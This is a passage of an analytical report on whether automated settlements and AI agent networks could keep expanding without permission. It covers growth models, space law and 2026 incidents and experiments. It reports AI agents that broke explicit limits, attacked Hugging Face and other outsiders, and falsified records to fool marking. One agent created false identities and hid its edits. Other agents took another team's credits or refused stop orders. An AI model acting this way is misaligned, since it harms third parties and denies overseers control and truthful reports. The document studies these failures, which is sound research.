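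*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports the case for faster growth. In its model, machines learn to do more tasks as data accumulates, while the economy also builds up capital. Output then grows without bound within a finite time, even if each additional piece of data helps much less than the last. But the model treats all tasks as alike, so it largely excludes the possibility that a task that is hard to automate will limit output.

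#### Energy and materials

Binder does not expect minerals to stop growth, since mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he estimates that copper mines in an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of metal, because the ore would be poorer. Industry could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant.

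Oil is a harder constraint. Binder estimates that building the machinery and structures for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. He suggests that industry could switch to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants, although at today's costs this would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. A reader objected that his solar estimate included only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed that this was not enough and that batteries could be expensive, so growth on solar power might be even slower.

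#### Permits and queues

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder gives a simple model of delay. If an economy would grow at rate r without delays, and new machinery waits L years before it starts work, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL).

If r is 0.8 a year, the doubling time is about 10 months without delays. A six-month wait lengthens it to 14 months, a two-year wait to 22 months and a five-year wait to almost three years. Long delays can slow growth a great deal, but they do not stop it.

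His faster estimates leave out some of the delays that matter most today. He assumes that AI eliminates regulatory time. He also excludes the years that customers wait for turbines and transformers, because those waits reflect queues rather than the time needed to build the equipment. Excluding the waits is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but it makes the estimates a poor guide to the early years.

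Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which shows how fast construction can go once a project has land and permission. A government could delay an industrial zone indefinitely by withholding either. Binder accepts that regulation will slow automation, but expects competition to prevent a complete stop. If one American state banned the robots, their makers could move to a neighboring one, and if one country banned them, another could gain a much larger industrial base. This is a prediction about politics, and his tables provide no evidence on it.

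#### Chips

Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought chip production would be the main bottleneck. One doubted that manufacturers could double their output of the most advanced chips every year with current technology. Another said it would be hard to quickly expand extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the finest circuits.

Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. But he acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail, and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. This is hard to avoid with input-output tables because they record average purchases across an industry, so they cannot show when hundreds of factories depend on a machine that only one company knows how to make.

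### A single site

None of these estimates measures how fast an isolated settlement could grow. The manufacturing sector in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate buys ore, electricity and much else from other industries. Binder's economy includes all the industries it depends on, but starts with a whole country's mines, roads and power stations.

He argues that his maximum rate also applies to an economy built from scratch. In his equations, an economy a millionth the size of America's could grow just as fast, because every industry shrinks in proportion. Real industries do not all shrink this way. For example, a 100-ton base on the Moon cannot run a chip plant at a millionth of its normal size.

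Binder comes closest to modelling a separate settlement in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, where investors send part of a country's output to a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they send 13 per cent of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they send only 0.1 per cent, because compounding makes up for most of the difference. But even 0.1 per cent of American GDP is roughly $30 billion a year, and the sector keeps receiving outside supplies throughout, whereas Moonbeam's colony gets nothing after its seed.

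There is less evidence for isolated sites. The NASA team assumed that its 100-ton factory would double every year. In Metzger and colleagues' low case, the lunar industry doubles about every five and a half years on average. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, an engineer estimated that a machine shop with human staff could duplicate itself in about a year. He thought that shrinking everything to a fifth of its size, along with other changes, could reduce this to five weeks, but nobody has built such a shop.

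An industrial zone on Earth could grow faster than its own machines can reproduce, because it could buy more machines. Its growth rate would then depend on how much money it had and how much others would sell to it. These purchases would help it satisfy premise 2 but weaken the case for premise 1.

A network of software agents could grow only as fast as it could pay for computers. If each agent earned a tenth more than it cost, as in the earlier example, and the network spent all its profit on more copies, it would grow by 10 per cent a month and double in a little over seven months. It could grow faster with outside investment, until it ran out of computers to rent or paying work.

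## What counts as expansion without authorisation

A settlement can grow very fast and still have permission for every step. Premise 3 holds only if the settlement grows beyond what anyone with the right to authorise its growth has approved, which can be harder to judge than its size or speed.

Suppose a company runs an automated factory zone and lets the zone's software spend up to $10 million a year without further approval. The software leases a neighbouring field for $200,000 a year. The lease is within the budget, but this shows only that someone agreed to the spending. Whether anyone agreed to a larger zone depends on the company's other instructions, the purpose of the money, the number of earlier leases, who approved this one, and what information they had.

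### Five ways to exceed permission

#### Breaking an explicit limit

If the company told the software to lease nothing beyond the river, and the field is beyond it, the lease is unauthorised however little it costs. Moonbeam's rule that the colony must ask before it spreads to an asteroid is a limit of this kind. These cases are the easiest to judge because people can compare what the machine did with a written rule.

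AI agents have already broken such rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), OpenAI told one of its internal models to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model spent about an hour finding a way out of its test environment so that it could make a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar case in October, in which its agents submitted a federal form after people had told them not to.

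An explicit limit works only if it covers the ways the software could expand. A ban on leasing land beyond the river would not stop the software from buying land there, or from paying a farmer there to run the zone's machines on his land.

#### Going beyond what the task implied

A company may set a budget for repairs and raw materials without mentioning land. If the system running the settlement uses that money to lease a field, it breaks no written rule but goes beyond what the money was for. One test is whether the person who set the task would have agreed if asked. The answer is often uncertain, and people may answer differently once they know the outcome. For example, if the field proved profitable, the company might say it would have agreed to the lease.

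Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant did so by removing a stranger from the list. The man had not forbidden this, presumably because he did not realise it was possible.

The company could avoid relying on implied limits by requiring permission for everything it had not explicitly allowed. But the managers of a zone with thousands of machines to repair might then receive more requests than they could read, and start approving them unread.

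#### Taking small permitted steps whose sum nobody approved

Suppose the company lets the zone expand by up to 5 per cent each month. The zone can double in 15 months and reach nearly 19 times its original area in five years without breaking the rule. If the company sets the budget as a share of the zone's revenue, the budget will not stop this expansion either, because it will grow with the zone.

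It is debatable whether anyone authorised the result. The company wrote the rule and could have worked out where it led, so it arguably accepted the consequences. But authorisation means permission for a given expansion, and perhaps nobody at the company ever considered a zone 19 times the size. Applied strictly, this definition would make much ordinary growth unauthorised, since nobody approved the present size of London. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the company would have needed someone's approval for the total if it had proposed it all at once. If a planning authority would have had to consent to the full-sized zone, the company evades that authority's decision by reaching the same size through small leases.

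A limit on the total prevents expansion through many small actions more reliably than a limit on each action. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that some American banks now limit how long their internal AI agents can keep working, which caps how much an agent can do in total.

#### Getting permission from someone not entitled to give it

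One program at the zone might request the lease and another approve it, so that the settlement in effect gave itself permission. A site manager might approve a lease that only the directors had the right to approve. Or the directors might approve the lease themselves and build a factory on land that the local authority had reserved for farming. In that last case, the machines would have done what their owner wanted, and the owner would have acted without authorisation.

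Who can give permission therefore depends on who else has rights in the matter. The company can decide alone how to arrange machines on its own floor, but it cannot waive its neighbours' rights. The man in Axios's example could not have authorised his assistant to cancel a stranger's place.

#### Getting permission through misleading reports

The directors might approve the lease because the software reported that the zone was full, when a third of its halls were empty. They had the right to approve it, but they based their decision on false information. The false report need not be deliberate, since a program that counted reserved halls as occupied would have the same effect.

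This kind of overstep is hard to detect because all the paperwork is in order. Someone would have to compare the report with the actual halls. The problem would be worst on the Moon, because the harder a settlement is to visit, the more its owners have to rely on its machines' reports.

### Authorisation and supervision on the Moon

Checking a plan before it starts cannot reveal what a settlement will do later. International space law reflects this. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the activities of private bodies in space, including on the Moon, "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (United Nations, 2002). Gerhard's legal commentary, *Artículo VI*, treats authorisation and continuing supervision under separate headings.

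Authorisation and supervision are separate duties. A state could authorise a lunar factory by licensing it and then never check on it again, or it could closely supervise a factory it had never authorised.

For a factory built by SpaceX, the appropriate state would presumably be the United States, though the treaty does not define the term. The American government would bear international responsibility for the factory as it does for its own space missions. Suppose it licensed a 100-ton factory that doubled in size every year. After four years, the machinery described in the licence would make up only a sixteenth of the machinery on the site. Article VI does not settle whether permission for the original factory covers the machines it builds. The government would have to decide whether to license a single landing, growth up to a certain mass, or growth without limit. Only a limit on mass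 would make the owners come back for permission as the factory grew.

The government would then have to check whether the factory had kept to its limit. The company could send regular reports, but it would base them on data from the factory's own machines. To guard against misleading reports, the government would need its own evidence, for example from a satellite in lunar orbit.

Article VIII of the treaty fits a self-growing factory less well. It lets a state keep jurisdiction and control over an object that it has registered and that was launched into space, but a digger made on the Moon from lunar iron would not have been launched. The article expressly includes objects constructed on a celestial body when it deals with ownership, but not when it deals with jurisdiction. Article VI avoids this problem because it covers activities, wherever the machines were made.

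Some limits on growth would be weaker than on Earth. Article II prevents any state from claiming lunar territory, so there would be no national landlord to refuse a lease and no local planning authority. Article IX requires a state to consult others before proceeding with an activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with theirs. Other states can also request consultation, but they cannot veto the activity. Article XI requires states to inform the UN, the public and scientists about their activities as far as feasible and practicable. Article XII gives other states' representatives access to any station on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, but this right is of little use to a state that cannot get there.

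### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had gone well beyond their tasks during cybersecurity tests. None of these software agents ran a settlement, but the incidents are the best evidence so far of how large groups of capable agents treat the limits people set.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, intending each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had shared an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most seem to have been looking for information about how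 the exercises were marked, hoping it would help them cheat.

The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each exercise, so the attack broke an explicit limit. Many agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was out of scope. As it gathered pace, 533 agents were active on the board. More than 90 per cent of them took part, though a few agents declined. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none that alerted anyone.

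Agents also treated posts on the message board as permission to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it judged its next step to be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents later began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents. A signature does not show that the agent giving an order had any right to give it.

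About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of the agent's own actions. All the examples they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the records were meant to fool the automatic marking system, not people. But people also rely on such records to supervise agents, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

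Supervision had failed before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, the company opened a security investigation, but the leaders responsible for it did not know about the board or understand its significance. They had the affected system rebuilt, which incidentally erased the board, and the tests resumed. According to Axios, new agents had set up another board within about two days. People had given permission again without information that their company already had, and this required no deception by the agents.

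OpenAI also had software to monitor agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several other warnings.

The independent investigation was also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed to answer seven questions, none of them about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

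#### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. According to IST, the incidents involved six runs and three different models, and the earliest was in April. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

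The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, might mean that the models rarely overstep, or only that they rarely had the chance. In one run the model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this would be "not okay". It then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead, and its software ran on fifteen computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test.

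This case does not fit neatly into the five kinds of overstep, because the model seems to have acted within its permission as it understood it, but was wrong about where it was. A mining robot with a faulty map could cross a boundary in the same way.

#### The AI Security Institute's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July, using seven models. The institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, although one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

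In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, and when someone challenged its submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. An agent also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

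AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, an instruction it said had not seemed necessary before. Most of the oversteps therefore broke limits that the task implied rather than explicit instructions, though few people would doubt that the task ruled out deceiving strangers. AISI noticed the activity through its general security monitoring three days after it began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

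#### Later reports

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another event, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. By then Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such failures, had listed 59 publicly reported incidents of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the incidents had a full root-cause explanation. The list does not measure how often agents overstep, because it leaves out unreported incidents and the many tasks that agents complete without trouble.

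#### How far the incidents resemble a settlement

The incidents show that agents can knowingly exceed their scope and that hundreds of them can organise themselves without being asked, but not that such an expansion could support itself. The testing organisations paid for the computers the agents ran on. One of Anthropic's models tried and failed to raise money for a phone number it needed to open an account.

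The expansion did not last, either. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board stopped early on 12 July, apparently because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents kept working inside OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". That is a fair description of those few days, but OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day its security team noticed, so it lost oversight for longer than it lost the ability to intervene. None of the agents built or took over any mines, factories or power stations.

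### Did faulty tests cause the oversteps?

Much of this behaviour occurred in tests whose conditions encouraged it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the company's test set, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent given an impossible exercise could succeed only by cheating, and it had a great deal of computing time. In some of AISI's runs, badly written instructions led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules. IST notes that in all the incidents it studied, the testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

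OpenAI later repeated the hacking exercises using the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. On this evidence, the incidents could mainly reflect careless testing.

But faulty tests do not explain every case. The assistant that took a stranger off a waiting list was not being tested. AISI reports that in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, had failed as much as security had. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal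 capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

Weak containment explains how the agents reached other people's systems, but not why so many of them carried on after noting that they had no permission. Impossible tasks explain part of that, but a settlement could face those too. If its owners demanded more output than its land could support, the software might have to choose between missing the target and crossing the boundary.

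The hundredfold reduction is the strongest evidence here against premise 3, because it suggests that careful operators could make oversteps rare. But if each agent overstepped a hundred times less often and the settlement grew to a hundred times as many agents, its owners would face as many oversteps as before.

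## Why a settlement would keep expanding

If a settlement leases a field without permission, its owners can cancel the lease. Premise 4 holds only if something keeps pushing the settlement to grow, so that it soon leases another field. The push could come from the goals of the software in charge, from selection among the settlement's machines and designs, or from people who want more of what it produces.

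### Goals that more resources would serve

Suppose the software running Moonbeam's colony has one aim, to deliver energy to Earth. More solar panels would help, as would more ore to build them and more robots to repair them. If the aim were to map the Moon or calculate the digits of pi, extra machines and electricity would also help. Steve Omohundro made this point in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is now known as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An agent could therefore gather resources without valuing them for their own sake.

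The argument assumes that the software running a settlement pursues long-term goals, that more resources would keep helping it achieve them, and that it has no stronger reason to stop.

A modest goal doesn't limit a colony's growth by itself, but a modest goal combined with a small penalty for growth might. Suppose the colony must supply a fixed amount of energy, any one of its power plants could supply all of it, and each plant is out of action a tenth of the time, independently of the others. The colony fails to deliver 10 per cent of the time with one plant, 1 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with three. A fourth plant would reduce the failures by only 0.09 percentage points, but software designed solely to meet the request would still build it, and then a fifth. If the software's goal also included a penalty for each new plant, it would soon stop building.

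Some philosophers think instrumental convergence shows much less than its supporters claim. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found some tendency to leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires and to keep more choices open, but no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. However, a settlement's owners would not pick its goals at random. They would probably choose something like producing energy or metal, which extra resources would clearly help it do, so Gallow's result is less reassuring about settlements than about AI in general.

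David Thorstad objects that even if power would help an agent, the agent might not pursue it, or might not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. The software running a settlement's factory, for example, might never try to take over the neighbouring farm, even if doing so would increase production, because its training did not give it that tendency.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the argument but doubts that it is much use for prediction. Often nobody can tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, whether a copper mine or a launch site would make a lunar settlement more powerful depends on the settlement's plans. According to Tarsney, the argument is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.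 If so, it is little help in predicting what a small settlement with ordinary choices would do, and more help once a settlement has grown very large.

### What AI agents do when resources are within reach

According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, experiments on power-seeking often measure whether a model eludes human control or beats an opponent by illegitimate means. In one experiment, models playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. Many experiments on power-seeking do not measure resource gathering directly, but two from 2026 come closer to testing whether agents take more than their task requires.

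#### Taking another team's credits

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten AI models on seven jobs of the kind a remote office assistant might do. In one job, a team is running out of credits for its online services. The agent can scale the services back or request an extension. It also has a tool that can move credits from another team, though such transfers normally require the finance department's approval. In another job, the agent can meet a deadline by using an account that nobody assigned to it and that has a larger computing allowance. Other jobs offer different shortcuts, such as disabling a shutdown control.

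The researchers wrote eight versions of each job, varying conditions such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut and whether the approved route worked. Each model tried each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The 5.1 per cent rate combines results from very different situations. The published differences between versions imply that 18 of the 86 cases occurred where the rules permitted the shortcut. Agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2 per cent) where the rules clearly forbade it and the approved route worked. They took it in 37 of 210 runs (almost 18 per cent) where the rules forbade it and the researchers had blocked the approved route. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference.

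When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the job and in only one if it did not. This fits the idea that agents gather resources as a means to an end. But they did not hoard resources: in one run, an agent that was 500 credits short took 500 credits from the other team and told the user that finance would reconcile the transfer later. It had little reason to take more, since each run could last at most half an hour of working time. A settlement's work never ends, so unlike these agents, it might have a reason to build up reserves.

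A smaller follow-up suggests that owners could reduce this behaviour. When the approved route was blocked, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs on the three jobs where shortcuts had been most common. Reminding the models to report obstacles instead of breaking rules cut this to 4 of 18. So did giving them an approved way to report an obstacle and accepting the report as finished work. A settlement's owners could likewise accept "we cannot meet this target within our boundary" as a satisfactory answer.

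#### Running a computer system

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system. Each model worked through ten maintenance tasks in a row and repeated the series ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. Another AI model judged whether they had done things the tasks did not require, such as hoarding resources, giving themselves extra privileges or hiding their actions.

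The judge flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent. Resource acquisition averaged only 0.87 per cent before correction. The true rates could be higher, because people checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks and the researchers had told the judge to overlook some unnecessary privileges that are standard practice. Azarm and colleagues also note that the tasks, which lasted at most 25 turns, may have been too short for gathering resources to be useful.

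Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it could see a list of future tasks and sometimes began the next one before anyone assigned it. The researchers attributed much of this to hallucination. Similarly, a mining robot that started digging the next crater because it was on a schedule would expand the settlement even if it had no goal of acquiring more resources.

Refusing to stop was much more common than power-seeking. The researchers sent some agents a security alert ordering them to abandon their task. The alert included a code that the agents' original instructions had told them to expect. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts because they might be fake. Such caution protects a system against impostors, but if a settlement's software treated its owners' order to stop building as a forgery, the settlement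 would keep growing even though the software had no goal of expanding it.

#### Does training make it worse?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so one might expect it to strengthen any tendency to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers had released versions from many stages of training. The researchers gave 16 of these versions the same 76 prompts, on subjects such as evading shutdown and running copies of itself, and had another AI model judge the answers.

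Before reinforcement learning began, the share of answers with power-seeking reasoning was 25.0 per cent after the first stage of fine-tuning and 38.2 per cent after the second. It peaked at 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end, so more reinforcement learning did not steadily increase such reasoning. But the experiment measured only a small model's written answers, not its actions, and at the peak a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers. The abstract and the main text also give different significance levels for the overall fall, although all of them meet the usual threshold.

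These experiments give some support to the argument from goals, mainly to a limited version of it. Agents sometimes take what they need to finish a task, most often when they can't finish it any other way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern, since they were stuck on exercises that no model had solved. There is little evidence yet that agents accumulate resources when no task calls for them.

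### Selection without intention

Even if Moonbeam's software started with the right goal, the colony might not keep it. Each generation of robots would build the next and pass on some of its errors, including errors in what it had learned.

This drift could end in several ways. The colony might stay close to its mission, if each departure triggered a stronger correction. It might change at random until something vital broke and it collapsed. Or it might come to grow for its own sake, because robots that made more copies of themselves would become more common, while robots that beamed energy to Earth would have less power left for building. Moonbeam's engineer fears this last outcome in any colony robust enough to avoid collapse.

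Suppose one robot in a million has an error that makes it build 10 per cent more copies per generation than the others, and its copies inherit the error. After about 145 generations, there would be as many faulty robots as normal ones. If the faulty robots built twice as many copies as the others, this would take only 20 generations. No robot would have to plan this or know it was happening.

The colony would need a control system to find and scrap faulty robots. But the robots would repair and rebuild that system, so errors could build up in it too. It would also be smaller than the colony it had to monitor. Because it would remove only the errors it detected, the errors that survived and spread would increasingly be ones it could not detect.

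#### Substrate-needs convergence

Moonbeam illustrates a broader theory called substrate-needs convergence, which Forrest Landry developed and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have explained. A substrate is the physical material that a machine or living thing is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction, describes the theory that self-sufficient AI will gradually evolve towards expanding itself, until it makes the Earth uninhabitable for living things. It claims that nobody could build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that avoided this, even in principle.

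Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. No controller can fully predict the effects of machinery that repairs and changes itself. Some of its parts will therefore come to promote growth more than anyone intended, and selection will make those parts more common. The fifth step is that preventing this would take more control than any system could have. In the later steps, Petillo argues that machines and living things need incompatible conditions (making silicon chips, for example, involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill people) and that the machines' conditions would prevail. Premise 4 doesn't depend on these later steps, since a settlement could keep expanding without making the Earth uninhabitable.

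Petillo aims to show only that the theory is plausible, and says that a proof of the fifth step is beyond the scope of his post. Instead, he compares two physical systems. In a gas, the movements of individual atoms average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in predicting their paths grow exponentially. If a settlement behaves more like the three bodies, controlling its long-term development could be extremely hard. But the comparison does not show which system a settlement would resemble.

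#### How accurately machines can copy themselves

Selection can act only on differences that copies inherit. If every robot ran the same software and built from the same plans, robots that favoured growth could not appear and spread.

Computers can copy files far more accurately than cells copy genes. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben look for ways to keep Ellery's proposed lunar machines from evolving. They put the average copying error rate in human DNA at about one in 100 million. Space systems routinely achieve one error in a billion bits, and Ellery and Eiben would like to reach one in a million billion.

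The NASA team's upper estimate for the length of a lunar factory's instructions was a trillion bits. At one error per billion bits, each copy would contain about 1,000 errors. At one error per million billion bits, only one copy in 1,000 would contain any, but a million factories would still include about 1,000 with altered instructions.

A further check could catch nearly all of these errors. After copying a file, a machine could calculate the copy's 64-bit checksum, a short number that depends on every bit, and reject the copy if its checksum differed from the original's. A random error would pass this test about once in 18 billion billion times. Most errors that passed would probably break something rather than produce a better builder. Ellery and Eiben suggest that designers might even make every change to the instructions fatal to the machine that inherits it.

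Ellery and Eiben are less confident than these figures might suggest. They write that evolutionary divergence in a growing population of self-copying machines appears inevitable, and that error correction may only slow it down. But if error correction slows it enough, the settlement could end before its machines diverge.

Someone replying to a critic under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* accepted that machines can correct errors in individual bits with high confidence. The theory's supporters expect most of the important changes to come instead from machines learning from their surroundings, engineers or robots altering the hardware, and existing parts connecting in new ways. Ellery and Eiben face a version of this problem. They want their robots' artificial neurons to stay fixed so that the robots cannot learn, but no two 3D-printed circuits come out quite alike, so each may need adjusting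 before it works properly.

Still, not all of these changes would pass to later machines. A digger with a worn bearing does not build diggers with worn bearings, and what it learns passes to other diggers only if the settlement copies it. Suppose a company owns ten automated zones, each adjusting its own planning software, and every new zone starts with a copy of the software from the zone that founded it. The versions used by zones that found more new zones will then become more common, even if every copy is perfect. The company could prevent this by installing one approved version everywhere, but it would lose much of what the zones had learned about local conditions.

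AI agents can also pass on behaviour without changing their own code. In the AI Security Institute's tests, they did this by leaving messages for later agents.

The selection argument is therefore much stronger for a settlement that learns and passes on what it learns than for one that repeats a fixed design. Unfortunately, a settlement may need to learn in order to survive without people, because its designers cannot foresee every problem it will meet.

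#### Whether small errors add up

A critic of the theory, commenting under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, agreed that some errors are almost inevitable but denied that they must build up until the whole system is out of control. The critic argued that people already operate complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent controller could put more effort into backups.

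Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has discussed the theory with its supporters, made a similar point on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He said that combining unreliable processes can produce a much more reliable one, provided they are good enough. If three controllers each make a wrong decision 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and the settlement follows the majority, it will go wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But voting helps only if the controllers make different mistakes, and three controllers that share a blind spot will all miss the same faulty robots.

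A defender of the theory answered the critic by citing Boeing. One of its aircraft lost a door in flight even though the company had increased its controls after two earlier crashes. The example shows that control can fail where nobody thought to look, but it doesn't show that failures must accumulate. After the door came off, American regulators grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them.

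In a discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen's longer statement of the argument, another critic called the theory plausible but said its outcome was not logically inevitable. He pointed to India, where the Hindu majority has long refrained from eating cows, a ready source of food. The reply was that self-sufficient machines are too different from people for such comparisons to work. People depend on one another and on the living world, which gives them reasons for restraint that the machines would lack.

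That is a good reason not to rely on the cow example. But a difference between machines and people does not prove the theory's claim that lasting restraint is impossible for any self-sufficient machinery. The theory has not shown that a settlement must drift towards growth, though it does identify a way this could happen unnoticed, especially in a settlement that learns.

### Demand from people

A settlement might also keep expanding because people keep asking it to. Its owners might want more revenue, its customers more energy, and its government a larger industry than a rival's. This could happen even if the machines worked perfectly and obeyed every instruction.

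Even people who worry about runaway growth can be reluctant to give up its benefits. Ellery and Eiben considered having a central factory make all the robots, which would prevent exponential growth and let people halt all production from one place. They rejected this as impractical because it would remove much of the appeal of self-copying machines. In their proposed lunar application, 13 generations would produce about two million machines.

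Once some people benefit from a settlement, others may have to use it too. One participant in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argued that useful technology becomes obligatory because anyone who does without it falls behind. If one steelmaker bought cheap electricity from an automated zone, its competitors might have to buy it too to stay in business. All the steelmakers would then have a reason to support the zone's next expansion.

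Rival governments could be in a similar position. Suppose two countries each have a growing lunar base. Both would prefer that the bases stop growing, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. Unless each can check what the other is doing, both may go on approving expansion. Rivalry does not always lead to continued growth, though. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits and inspections.

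Demand can also run out, as the idle days on Tesla's Cybercab line suggest. Britain used less electricity in 2023 than in 2005, although its economy had grown. If demand for a settlement's energy rose by 3 per cent a year, it would take more than 23 years to double, so a settlement that doubled in size every year would soon have far more energy than it could sell.

Ordinary demand could keep a settlement growing for decades, but perhaps slowly enough for people to respond. If so, premise 2 of the wider argument would fail. Demand for AI computing might grow much faster, as Musk assumes in his plans for lunar satellite factories, but a seller's plans are weak evidence of what buyers will want.

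Demand also fits poorly with premise 3, because growth is not an overstep if everyone entitled to approve it has done so. Growth driven by demand leads more directly to the other danger, that the owners gain too much power.

Demand could still lead to unauthorised growth indirectly. If owners demand more than the permitted land can support, the software has no approved way to meet the target. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents took the most shortcuts in that situation. Owners who raised the target every year would keep recreating that situation, even if they corrected every overstep.

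### Comparing the arguments

| Source of pressure | What the argument assumes | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
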